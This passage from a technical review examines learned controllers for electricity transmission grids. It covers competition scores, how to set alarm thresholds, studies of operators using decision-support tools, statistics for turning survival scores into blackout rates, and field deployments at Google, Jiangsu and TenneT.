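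This task makes timely warnings easier because the agent no longer has to predict when a fault will happen. But the agent is not penalized for marking a line that never fails, so it could leave dozens of lines marked all week, and an operator might soon stop looking at them.

Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) presents the winning agent from Artelys, an optimisation company. The agent combined several parts:

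- A threshold on present or forecast loadings decided whether to intervene.
- A neural network proposed switching actions. It first learned to imitate a greedy agent and then trained further with PPO.
- If switching was not enough, an optimiser added redispatching and curtailment.
- A return rule undid earlier changes, and could do so in one area while another needed a remedy.

Artelys doesn't explain how the agent chose which lines to mark. The table gives the final scores, with the weights from the scoring code in Grid2Op (2023).

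| Team | Operation (60%) | Renewables (15%) | Alerts (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second place | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
| Third place | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

Artelys scored slightly below the runner-up on operation and well below it on renewables, but won by 0.85 points because its alerts added 3.04 points more to its total than the runner-up's did. The similar operating scores suggest that Artelys' agent was better at judging its own limits, not just better at surviving.

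### Setting the alarm threshold

On a real grid, the alarm threshold should depend on costs rather than competition points. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, such as the operator's time and any unnecessary redispatching. Let C_M be the extra loss from not calling when a blackout follows. An alarm is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a missed alarm costs 50 times as much as a false one, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

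In an invented example, a controller encounters 10,000 risky states, 200 of which would lead to a blackout if nobody called the operator. The predicted probability of a blackout without a call is 0.1% for 6,000 states, 1% for 3,000, 8% for 800 and 50% for 200. The predictions are accurate on average, and whenever an alarm is raised, the operator prevents any blackout that would have followed. The unit of loss is one false alarm.

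| Alarm threshold | Alarms | False alarms | Missed blackouts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 30% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 5,100 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 836 | 36 | 2,636 |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 3,806 | 6 | 4,106 |
| Always call | 10,000 | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 |

The 2% threshold has the lowest total cost, but five out of six of its alarms are false, which may be too many for an operator to keep taking them seriously. If the operator started ignoring half of the alarms, missed blackouts would rise from 36 to 118 and the total cost would rise to 6,736. The 30% threshold would then be better, provided that the operator still responded to its rarer alarms. The right threshold therefore depends on how operators react to false alarms as well as on the cost of each one.

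The calculation also needs reliable probabilities. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected about 40,000 failures of three agents on the simulated 118-substation grid from 2022. They trained models to predict whether the grid would survive or would fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The best model, which combined many small decision trees, chose correctly among these four outcomes 82% of the time and distinguished survival from failure 87% of the time.

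Half the states in the data came shortly before a failure, a far higher share than in normal operation. Suppose only 1% of risky states lead to failure and the model is right 87% of the time, whether or not a failure follows. In 10,000 risky states, it would raise 87 correct alarms and 1,287 false ones. Its probabilities would also need rescaling, because a 50% prediction from balanced data would correspond to a real risk of only about 1%.

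Line loading alone gave little warning of many failures. In the largest group, 39% of all failures, the grid differed from its reference topology at an average of 5.5 substations. One step before failure, ρ_max averaged only 1.03 in this group, compared with 1.43 in failures with many disconnected lines. A failure predictor therefore needs an input that measures how far the controller has moved the grid from its reference topology.

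### Advice with the operator in charge

A controller can also leave every decision to a person. Dorfer and colleagues built a demonstration of this on a simulated grid:

1. The Grid State Observer detects an unsafe state and starts the tree search.
2. The screen shows a ranked list of candidate switching actions, along with other safety information such as an N-1 check of the resulting states.
3. The operator tests candidates in a power flow simulation and confirms one.
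4. The software applies the action and passes the new state to the observer.

The software suggests actions in less than a second, which leaves almost all the available time for the operator. However, its list has a top entry even when none of the actions would make the grid safe, so the screen should clearly show when that is the case.

An agent that only advises, leaving the operator to confirm each action, interrupts the operator more often than one that acts on its own and raises alarms. The 2021 winner acted 23.5 times a week on average but raised only about four alarms, so requiring confirmation for every action would have caused over five times as many interruptions.

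An operator who is called only for the hardest cases gets less practice and may lose track of the grid. Marot and colleagues call this the "out-of-the-loop" effect. Operators who suddenly have to take over may not know what the problem is or where it is. Having operators confirm each action could prevent this, but only if they check the suggestions. After months of good advice, they might accept the top suggestion without checking it.

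### What tests with operators found

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions in its control room. The tool suggests several ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours and shows the advantages and drawbacks of each. It uses an optimisation method rather than a reinforcement-learning agent.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Everyone completed the 11 tasks, four of them without any help. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated usability at 92 and workload at 0, but the researchers had chosen two of them because they had done especially well on the tasks. The test included no poor suggestions, so it doesn't show whether operators would notice one.

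An earlier experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States found too little trust in machine advice. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid Contingency Analysis* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), an engineer with control-room experience solved simulated grid problems with and without a neural network's recommendations. The engineer often disregarded the recommendations and performed about equally well either way. Heart-rate measurements suggested a slightly higher mental load with the tool.

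Some of the reasons were practical. The tool identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and its suggestions often departed from normal procedures. The experiment had only one participant, so it is more useful for finding such problems than for estimating how operators in general would respond.

Operators may also have little attention to spare for another screen. For the thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators during parts of two shifts. They had to combine large amounts of information from many separate tools.

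Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose adapting the software's advice to the time available. During an outage, the operator would limit the search to the affected region and get a single plan quickly. Hours ahead, the operator and the software would refine a set of plans together. A day ahead, they would compare different weather forecasts without committing to a plan. The researchers have not yet measured whether these designs improve decisions.

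None of these tests measured loss of skill, which would require observing operators for months or years. They also did not expose operators to a long series of true and false alarms from a learned controller. The values in the attention budget, such as 1.5 alarms per day, are therefore assumptions rather than measured limits.

The European project AI4REALNET may provide better evidence. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and covers power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's evaluation plan has 62 indicators, 12 scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, according to the European Commission's progress report on CORDIS, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The GridOptions study appears to be the only test with grid operators in the project's CORDIS publication list.

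The project is also combining its software in a platform called AINETUS. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes learned grid controllers, a module that predicts their failures, and a screen that shows operators warnings and suggestions. As of February 2026, the project planned to integrate these parts at RTE in April. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that LF Energy, an open-source foundation, will host the platform.

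The project's researchers have also considered how to preserve operators' skills. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues suggest that software should sometimes require operators to think or contribute instead of just giving them an answer. For example, an operator might have to propose a switching action before seeing the ranked list. That would take time, so it would suit planning for the next day better than an emergency. The software could also show operators patterns in their own decisions.

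### When the call comes too late

In Grid2Op, an alarm raised only after a line overloads normally leaves the operator at most ten minutes before the line disconnects. In the Pacific Northwest experiment, the engineer usually needed about five minutes to start carrying out a solution. Some remedies also depend on other people. Koster saw operators who had to wait for power companies to respond before reducing a plant's output.

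The calculation for the activation threshold can include this delay. If loading can rise by g per step, a remedy takes d steps to work and the operator needs h steps to decide, the call has to come at a loading of

$$\rho_{\text{call}} \le 1-(d+h)\,g.$$

In the earlier maintenance example, where loading rose by 5 percentage points per step, an automatic controller had to act by 80%. If an operator needs ten minutes to decide, the software has to call them by 70%. If the operator gets the 35 minutes that Marot and colleagues consider ideal, it has to call by 45%. A fixed threshold that low would cause constant false alarms, so the software needs a forecast that shows the loading will keep rising.

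A late call is also less valuable. C_M is roughly q·L, where L is the loss from a blackout and q is the chance that the operator can prevent it. If L is 100 times the cost of a false alarm and q is 50%, the alarm threshold is about 2%, as before. If so little time remains that q is only 2%, the threshold rises to 33%. An alarm that late may still help the operator prepare to restore power, but it is mostly too late to ask for a decision.

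The software therefore needs a point at which it stops waiting for the operator and acts. In the maintenance example, it could call the operator at 70% and start the reserve station itself at 80% if nobody had answered. If it weren't authorized to do that, the line could overload and disconnect before anyone acted on its suggestions.

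## Testing how long the system stays stable

The best controller that Zetto and colleagues trained survived 98.43% of a 28-day test period on average. Even with that score, the chance of a blackout within a year is about one in three if blackouts come at a constant rate. An engineer deciding whether to trust a controller needs to know this failure rate, how long the test was, and which faults it included.

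### What each measure leaves out

Most papers report steps survived, the average share of an episode that passes before a blackout. Van der Sar and colleagues also report how many episodes an agent completed and how much of the time a line was overloaded. The table gives their results on the simulated 14-substation grid without an opponent. The greedy agent simulated all 133 actions, and the combined agent used the best settings from the separate experiments.

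| Agent | Episodes completed | Steps survived | Time overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0% | 20.90% | 0.185% |
| Standard PPO agent | 78.6% | 87.31% | 0.008% |
| Combined PPO agent | 94.0% | 96.85% | 0.013% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 100% | 0.014% |

Measuring the percentage of steps survived gives partial credit for failed episodes. An agent whose grid blacked out after 27 days of every 28-day episode would score 96% without completing one. Counting only completed episodes treats each of these episodes as a failure, but the result depends heavily on episode length.

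Time overloaded can make a worse agent look better, because a cascade can bring down the grid within a few steps and so add very little to the total. The standard PPO agent had the lowest time overloaded in the table, yet the grid blacked out in more than a fifth of its episodes.

The number of interventions is also hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that intervenes more often can also be more reliable. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) compared a greedy agent with an "N-1 agent", which simulates each action together with the loss of each of several lines and picks the action with the best worst-case result. Over almost 28,000 simulated days without faults, the greedy agent took 25,843 actions and failed on 0.27% of the days, or about 75. The N-1 agent took 51,716 actions and completed every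 day.

None of these measures records how bad a blackout was. Grid2Op ends the episode as soon as one consumer loses its connection, so a "blackout" can be anything from one disconnected town to the collapse of the whole grid.

### From a score to a failure rate

Suppose blackouts come at a constant rate of x per episode. The chance that the grid is still running after a fraction u of the episode is then e^(−xu). Averaging this over the episode gives

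$$\text{share survived} = \int_0^1 e^{-xu}\,du = \frac{1-e^{-x}}{x}.$$

When x is small, this is about 1 − x/2, because a blackout cuts off half an episode on average. A score of 98.43% gives x ≈ 0.032. A year contains about 13 episodes of 28 days, so the expected number of blackouts per year is 0.41, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.41), or about 34%.

| Steps survived over 28 days | Blackouts per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
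|---|---|---|
| 87.31% | 3.6 | 97% |
| 96.85% | 0.84 | 57% |
| 98.43% | 0.41 | 34% |
| 99.62% | 0.10 | 10% |

The same score implies more frequent blackouts when episodes are shorter. Surviving 98.43% of a seven-day episode corresponds to about 1.7 blackouts a year, four times as many as for a 28-day episode.

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every day, regardless of the season or how long the agent has been switching. Van der Sar and colleagues also report completed episodes, so their results can be used to check this assumption. For the combined agent, a survival of 96.85% implies that it should complete 93.8% of its episodes, and it completed 94.0%. For the standard agent, the formula gives 75.7%, and the actual figure was 78.6%. The assumption seems reasonable for these agents.

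The failure rate behind the 98.43% average is less certain, because Zetto and colleagues don't report how many episodes the agent completed. The average alone would fit an agent that blacked out immediately in 1.57% of episodes, but also one that blacked out about ten and a half hours before the end of every episode. They report a standard deviation of 515 steps between scenarios, whereas a constant blackout rate would give about 800. The lower figure could mean that blackouts were more frequent but came later in the month, or it could be chance, since each training run had only a few blackouts. The 98.43% is also an average of peak scores, so the real failure rate is probably higher than the table suggests.

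### How much testing a claim needs

If blackouts come at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Suppose a designer wants to claim fewer than one blackout in ten years, with 95% confidence. The test has to be long enough that a controller with λ = 0.1 would get through it without a blackout only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-0.1\,T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{0.1} \approx 30 \text{ years}.$$

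That is about 390 independent 28-day episodes without a failure. One blackout during the test raises the requirement to about 47 years, and two raise it to 63.

The table shows the same calculation for three controllers that never failed in their tests on 14-substation grids: the learned controller with a Gibbs prior (Dogoulis and Cordy), the greedy search (van der Sar and colleagues), and the N-1 search agent (de Jong and colleagues). The validation set for the greedy search probably held about 100 episodes.

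| Controller | Simulated time without a blackout | What the test rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs prior | 5 weeks | More than 31 blackouts a year |
| Greedy search | About 7.7 years | More than one blackout every 2.6 years |
| N-1 search | About 76 years | More than one blackout every 25 years |

All three have a perfect score, but only the N-1 search has been tested enough to support a claim of one blackout in ten years, and that claim applies only to a small grid without faults.

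The 76 years also consist of separate days, and the grid returned to its reference topology every night. Many short runs can replace a long one only if nothing carries over from one day to the next. A controller that slowly switches the grid into fragile configurations could pass thousands of one-day tests and fail in its second week. A good test therefore needs many long episodes. The longest episodes in these studies last about a month.

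At such low failure rates, simulator errors begin to matter. De Jong and colleagues left out 3 of the 1,000 scenarios because Grid2Op's power flow solver failed without any error by the agent. That is about one false blackout every 26 simulated years. Anyone testing for failures rarer than that would have to check whether the controller or the solver caused each blackout.

### New faults in the same weeks

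Researchers often get more test runs by repeating the same scenarios with new random seeds, which change events such as the opponent's attacks. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (*Managing power grids through topology actions*, 2023) tested six agents on 24 test weeks from the 2020 robustness competition, running each week with 30 seeds. Each agent was tested for almost 14 simulated years, but on only 24 different weeks of demand, wind and sunshine.

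Repeating the same week with different random seeds shows how much an agent's results depend on which lines fail. The agents' competition scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points between seeds, and the best average was 49. Two equally good agents, each run on one randomly chosen seed, would typically score several points apart. The top two teams in the 2023 competition finished 0.85 points apart. If scores there varied as much, that margin was too small to tell which agent was better.

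Running an agent with new seeds doesn't test it on different weather. In these tests, every agent failed more often in the weeks from November to March than in the summer weeks, so a test made up mostly of summer weeks would make a controller look safer than it is. Dorfer and colleagues' 520 episodes also cover a limited range of weather, because they come from only 52 different weeks.

Repeated runs of the same week are not independent, so the 390 episodes provide less information than 390 independent ones would. To estimate the uncertainty fairly, an analyst should resample whole weeks with all their seeds, not individual runs.

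### What faults do to the scores

Van der Sar and colleagues repeated their tests with an opponent, and no agent completed an episode. The do-nothing agent survived 1.92% of the period, the combined learned agent 8.65%, and greedy search 9.03%, or about two and a half days of a 28-day episode.

The likely reply is that the test was close to impossible. Van der Sar and colleagues themselves note that de Jong and colleagues had found the same kind of grid almost entirely inoperable without certain lines. The evidence comes from running the greedy agent for whole days with one line missing:

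- Without a line on the high-voltage side, it completed more than 96% of days.
- Without one of the usable transformers, or one particular low-voltage line, it completed between 68% and 97%.
- Without most of the other low-voltage lines, it failed on almost every day.
- One connection could not be removed at all, because the remaining grid would have been invalid.

The opponent is designed to attack twice a day, for four hours each time. If one attack in five were fatal whatever the agent did, a perfect agent would last five attacks on average, or two and a half days. Greedy search lasted almost exactly that long. The real share of attacks that no agent could survive is unknown, so the low scores could reflect weak agents, an impossible test, or both. Running an exhaustive search on each outage before the test would show the best result any agent could achieve.

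### A fairer opponent

De Jong and colleagues used the same attack pattern but limited it to six lines that the grid can do without. They tested the two search agents and a neural network trained to imitate them. The network learns from examples of good decisions instead of a reward, so this is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. In the versions with a backup, the software first simulates the network's choice, and a search agent takes over if a line exceeds its limit in the simulation.

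The days completed in the table are their results. The other two columns convert these figures with the constant-rate formula.

| Agent | Days completed | Average time between blackouts | Equivalent steps survived over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 46.57% | 1.3 days | 5% |
| Greedy search | 81.79% | 5 days | 18% |
| Network alone | 86.33% | 7 days | 24% |
| N-1 search | 92.39% | 13 days | 40% |
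| Network with greedy backup | 93.76% | 16 days | 46% |
| Network with N-1 backup | 95.17% | 20 days | 54% |

With the fairer opponent, greedy search would survive about 18% of a month, twice as long as against the harsher one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the grid, and one reset the topology every night. Still, it suggests that impossible attacks explain only part of the poor scores. Even the best agent in the table blacked out about every three weeks.

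Real lines fail much less often than twice a day, so the chance of a blackout per attack is more useful than the chance per day. The network with N-1 backup completed 99.97% of days without attacks, so attacks caused nearly all its blackouts. About 2.5% of attacks led to a blackout, compared with about 10% for greedy search. If a real grid lost one of these lines ten times a year, it would black out about once every four years under the network with N-1 backup and about once a year under greedy search. However, N-1 security requires the grid to survive every such loss.

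Frequent attacks also make testing faster. If an agent survived 300 attacks without a blackout, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would cause one. At two attacks a day, this takes 150 simulated days. The result would only apply to faults like the ones in the test. Here the opponent left at least an hour between outages, so it never took out two lines at once, which a storm could do.

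### Learned controllers against greedy search

A learned controller should have to beat greedy search to justify the extra work of training it, but learned agents acting alone rarely do. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, greedy search did better both with and without an opponent. Limiting greedy search to nine actions that experts considered robust raised its survival against the opponent to 9.94%, but cut its survival without the opponent from 100% to 52%. Testing under only one of these conditions would have led to the wrong choice of actions.

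Lehna and colleagues made the comparison on a larger grid with 36 substations. They gave a greedy agent additional actions chosen for N-1 security and a rule for returning to the reference topology, and its average score rose from 38.44 to 48.90. A reinforcement-learning agent with the same actions and rule scored 49.12, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). They concluded that success depends mainly on having the right set of actions.

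The controllers that combined a network with a search did better than greedy search in the tests with the fairer opponent. On the 118-substation grid, Dorfer and colleagues' network also beat greedy search when the software simulated the network's top 25 suggestions. In both cases, the controller had learned which actions to try but still checked them in a simulation.

The network has a clearer advantage in speed. On the 14-substation grid, the N-1 search took 4.7 seconds per decision, while the network with N-1 backup took 0.09 seconds. The search still fits well within a five-minute step on that grid, but on a grid with 70,000 possible actions and 186 lines, a full N-1 search would need about 13 million power flow calculations per decision, so some other method has to narrow down the actions first.

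### Larger grids and unfamiliar conditions

Results on larger grids are much worse than the 98.43%. Marchesini and colleagues found that no agent survived a third of a month on grids with 36 or 118 substations, which corresponds to a blackout at least every eleven days. In the 2026 tests by Dogoulis and Cordy, the best agent on the 118-substation grid survived 36% of a week, or about one blackout every 2.7 days. That grid includes an opponent and imitates the French power system around 2035, with more wind and solar power. Dorfer and colleagues' combined controller, which could also use redispatching, did better on the 2022 grid, where its 82.1% over seven days corresponds to a blackout every 17 days.

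A controller may also perform worse on a grid that differs from the one it trained on. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, tested this with outages of two lines that were never out of service in the training data. A standard neural network picked the same action as the search agents 76.6% of the time in familiar conditions, but only 34.7% of the time with the new outages. A graph neural network's agreement with the search agents fell less, from 78.5% to 65.1%.

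The effect on survival was smaller, because there is often more than one good action. When an opponent attacked the two unfamiliar lines, the standard network completed 83.74% of days on its own and the graph network completed 88.02%. Adding N-1 backup raised the graph network to 95.41%. A graph network trained on those outages reached 98.52% with the same backup, which means it blacked out on about a third as many days.

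This was still the same 14-substation grid with one line missing. Moving to a different grid is harder because the list of possible actions changes too. LJN, the specialised agent that did best in Dogoulis and Cordy's tests on the largest grid, can't run on another grid until someone generates a new set of actions, which takes a lot of computation. Malik's transfer to a larger grid was too easy a test to show whether agents can transfer between grids in general.

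A software update can break an agent. The learned agent that came second in the 2020 robustness competition performed poorly on all 30 seeds when Lehna and colleagues ran it on a newer version of Grid2Op. Engineers should therefore repeat the whole test after changing the simulator, the grid or the controller.

Training for faults can also make a controller worse in normal conditions. Van der Sar and colleagues trained one standard PPO agent with an opponent and another without one. Against that opponent, the agent trained with it survived 5.74% of the period, slightly more than the other agent's 4.69%. When there were no attacks, it survived only 57.89%, while the other agent survived 87.31%. A test report should include results with and without attacks.

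### What a steady-flow test can't detect

Grid2Op calculates the flows before and after a switching action but not the transition between them. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that switching a line is itself a significant disturbance. Several changes in quick succession can cause instabilities that develop over a few milliseconds to tens of seconds. A controller could therefore survive every step in Grid2Op with a sequence of actions that would make a real grid unstable.

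Han and colleagues therefore treat moving from one topology to another as a separate problem. In their method, operators switch one line at a time and wait for the grid to settle before the next change. Between changes, they can adjust other equipment, such as generator voltages or batteries, because a good switching order may not be enough.

They also propose measuring how "bumpy" the path is. Suppose a line is at 70% before a two-step change and 60% afterwards, but reaches 95% in between. Counting the steps survived would miss the rise to 95%, but their measure would include it. It also counts unnecessary back-and-forth movement and the swings after each switch.

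Dynamics could affect the choice of reference topology. The argument for joined busbars is that they provide parallel paths, but Han and colleagues cite research on microgrids in which loops in the network reduced the stability margin. Finding out whether this matters on a transmission grid would require a dynamic simulation.

The tests also cover only some kinds of fault. The opponent disconnects lines, whereas the Iberian blackout developed as power plants disconnected because of high voltage. The grids are also simpler than real ones. Most tests allow two busbars per substation. Grid2Op now supports more, but van der Sar and colleagues knew of no study that had used this option. Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff from three grid operators, consider more realistic simulators a necessary step before deployment.

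Engineers can check the switching without a full dynamic simulation of 30 years, which would take far too long. They can run the controller in Grid2Op, record every action, and replay only those moments in a simulator that models generators, voltage control and protection. The greedy agent in the tests by de Jong and colleagues acted less than once a day on average, so its 76 simulated years would require about 26,000 short replays. Each replay should also include a fault shortly after the switch, since a new topology can be stable until something else fails.

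## Putting such controllers into operation

By 2018, neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centres. In the best-documented cases on transmission grids, the software has only made suggestions.

### Direct control of cooling plants

Google moved from advice to automatic control of its data centre cooling in about two years. In 2016, it and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some better practices from the system but found that applying its recommendations took too much work. The operators asked whether the software could achieve similar energy savings without their having to apply the settings.

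The later version reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use. The software discards any option that would break a safety constraint or that it has little confidence in. It sends the best remaining option to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. If the software breaks a constraint anyway, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules. Google first restricted the software to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen it later.

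Gamble and Gao put the savings at about 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier. They compare the plants with their own past performance rather than with ordinary controls running in the same weather. Their curve is also a trailing twelve-month average, so part of the rise may come from older months dropping out.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with the equipment maker Trane to run a better comparison at two sites. A learned controller and the ordinary rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

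The researchers had no accurate simulator, so the software learned from the plants' own records. These records contained little evidence of what other settings would do, because the ordinary controller had rarely varied many of its settings. Some models predicted past energy use well without using the settings at all, so they were useless for choosing an action. To catch this, the researchers changed one setting in the model's input, such as a chiller's target temperature, by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect. Grid records probably have the same weakness, because operators tend to use the same few switching actions.

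The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on later measurements, such as water temperatures. It could guarantee the limits on settings by never proposing a forbidden value, but it had to predict the measurements. Several networks made each prediction, and the software kept an action a only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u,$$

where μ_c is the average prediction, σ_c is the spread between the networks, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.0°C, and the networks predict 6.7°C with a spread of 0.2°C. The action passes with α = 1, because the sum is 6.9°C, but fails with α = 2.

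The learned controller kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary one did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations of limits on settings left no permitted action. Facility managers had never needed to write their limits down so exactly. They could tolerate a few violations, which makes cooling a much easier test of safety than running a power line that disconnects after ten minutes of overload.

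Researchers disagree about whether Google's data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the two building trials but leaves out the data centres until a public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres. The safeguards would work with either kind of controller.

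### Suggestions in grid control rooms

In November 2019, several designers of the agent that won that year's competition helped install a learned voltage controller in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. The controller continued a line of research called Grid Mind. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how it reads the state of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang every five minutes, then proposes voltage settings for 12 generators at five power plants.

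Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the controller produced valid settings for 99.41% of 7,249 recorded grid states. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 of these states. The proposed settings corrected the voltages in 1,014 of them and improved them in the other five. The settings also reduced line losses by 3.6% on average.

These figures come from power flow calculations on live data. Apparently no one carried out the proposals on the real grid, since Diao and colleagues call the results numerical studies. The calculations therefore can't show whether a long series of the software's own actions would keep the grid stable. Diao and colleagues describe a separate pilot as still under way, in which the software would automatically switch voltage-control equipment in a small zone.

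A rate of 99.41% also leaves about 43 states without valid settings, or almost two for each day of data. The six-week period contained about 12,000 five-minute steps, so roughly 40% are missing from the results. If the software skipped states for which the power flow calculation found no solution, the missing steps may include some of the hardest cases.

Members of the same team then found that the task may not need reinforcement learning (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*). A network trained only on examples of successful settings failed on 21 of 1,000 test cases from Jiangsu. The reinforcement-learning agent failed on 22 when it always chose its top-ranked action, and it took longer to train. Most of these voltage problems need only one correction, so an agent gains little from learning to plan ahead.

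Up to 1,000 random attempts failed on only 13 of the same cases. Probably no generator setting would have worked in those 13, so a controller facing such a case should call a person instead of trying again. Zhou and colleagues found that these cases form a clearly separate group in the data, so software might be able to recognise them in advance.

TenneT's GridOptions tool gives its advice the evening before. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version for nine substations on a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the flows. The method has four steps:

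1. Calculate the line loadings for every permitted topology at each time step of the next day, including the loss of any single component.
2. Keep the topologies that stay within the limits for the longest time.
3. Find sequences of topologies that balance low line loading against little switching.
4. Show the operator a selection, checked with the simulator that the control room already uses.

The preference for long-lasting topologies resembles the rule in the AlphaZero controller. GridOptions, which involves no learning, allows at most three split substations at once and requires at least two lines on every busbar, because single-line busbars are fragile. Simple plans often lowered the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

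Computing a new set of plans every evening took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each time. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist of plans, which TenneT revises about once a month after going through the new plans with the operators.

Planning a day ahead also leaves less for a learned controller to do. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses TenneT's data to find every plan for the day that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. The result holds for a chosen set of topologies and a simplified model of line loading. To improve on this, a learned planner would have to work on larger grids, run faster, or cover something the model leaves out, such as voltage.

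Such plans fit into European operators' existing routine. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), operators forecast congestion a day ahead and again during the day, then relieve it by switching, redispatching or trading power between market zones. Dorfer and colleagues note that operators deal with most congestion in advance. A learned real-time controller would mostly face what the plan missed, such as unexpected faults, which is where controllers tested in simulation do worst.

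### How the cases compare with the design

| System | Role of the software | Check for unsafe states | Fallback | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Direct control | Continuous monitoring of safety constraints | Neutral state or ordinary rules | Operators can override it at any time |
| Two building sites | Direct control on alternate days | Prediction of constraint violations | Ordinary rule-based controller | Managers set and adjust the limits |
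| Jiangsu | Proposed settings | Check of voltages and line flows | None described | None described |
| GridOptions | Proposed day plans | N-1 check on the forecast | Joined busbars as the default | Operators make every decision |

The learned controllers all choose settings every five minutes, even when the plant is safe, because they also try to save energy, which a safe plant can still waste. The cooling cases therefore support safeguards such as a second check and a return to ordinary rules, but they don't test an activation threshold, which would keep the controller idle until a state becomes unsafe. Google's override also depends on an operator noticing a problem, whereas an alarm of the kind tested in the grid competitions would alert the operator.

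One of the building trials took place at a university plant that cooled several buildings, much like a small district cooling network. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) applies the same kind of learning to district cooling. None of the four cases involves a water, gas or district heating network. Results from cooling may not carry over to those systems, since a loss of gas pressure is far more dangerous than a building that is slightly too warm.

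### From replay to control

Google, the Jiangsu team and TenneT each followed part of a similar process. The table combines their steps into one sequence. Based on the simulator results, it also lists evidence that an operator should probably require.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move on | Signs that it should move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | The software runs on recorded days and past faults | It beats doing nothing and greedy search on unseen days, and its actions pass a dynamic simulation | Not applicable |
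| Shadow running | It receives live data but can't affect the grid | Harmful proposals are rare in every season, and sensor faults don't mislead it | Proposals get worse after a change to the grid |
| Advice | Operators see its proposals and decide | Operators use good proposals and reject deliberately bad ones | Operators confirm everything unread, or ignore the tool |
| Limited control | It carries out a few reversible actions in one area | Limits hold, and the fallback works in drills | A harmful action passes the checker, or vetoes become frequent |
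| Wider control | It gets more actions or a larger area | The same evidence again for each extension | The same signs as under limited control |

A controller that rarely acts takes a long time to test in shadow running. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of its proposals is harmful requires about 3,000 proposals with no harmful ones. At the rate at which the 2021 competition winner acted on its simulated grid, that would take about two and a half years, and longer on the many real grids that have fewer faults. Replaying past emergencies can supply more cases.

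Shadow running also can't show the effects of actions the software proposes but the operator doesn't take. If the software proposes splitting a substation and the operator redispatches instead, the next measurements reflect only the redispatching, so engineers have to simulate the split from that point on.

Google automated its cooling largely because carrying out recommendations by hand took operators too much work. A controller that updates its settings every five minutes can make 288 recommendations a day, while the 2021 competition winner acted only three or four times a day. Operators could confirm three or four switching actions a day themselves, so saving them work is a weak reason to automate switching. The case for automation is stronger when a remedy has to start before a person could study the problem.

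The Jiangsu pilot is a good model for limited control because it is confined to a small zone and uses equipment that can be switched back. A grid operator could also use a shortlist like TenneT's and let the software choose by itself only among configurations that human operators have already approved.

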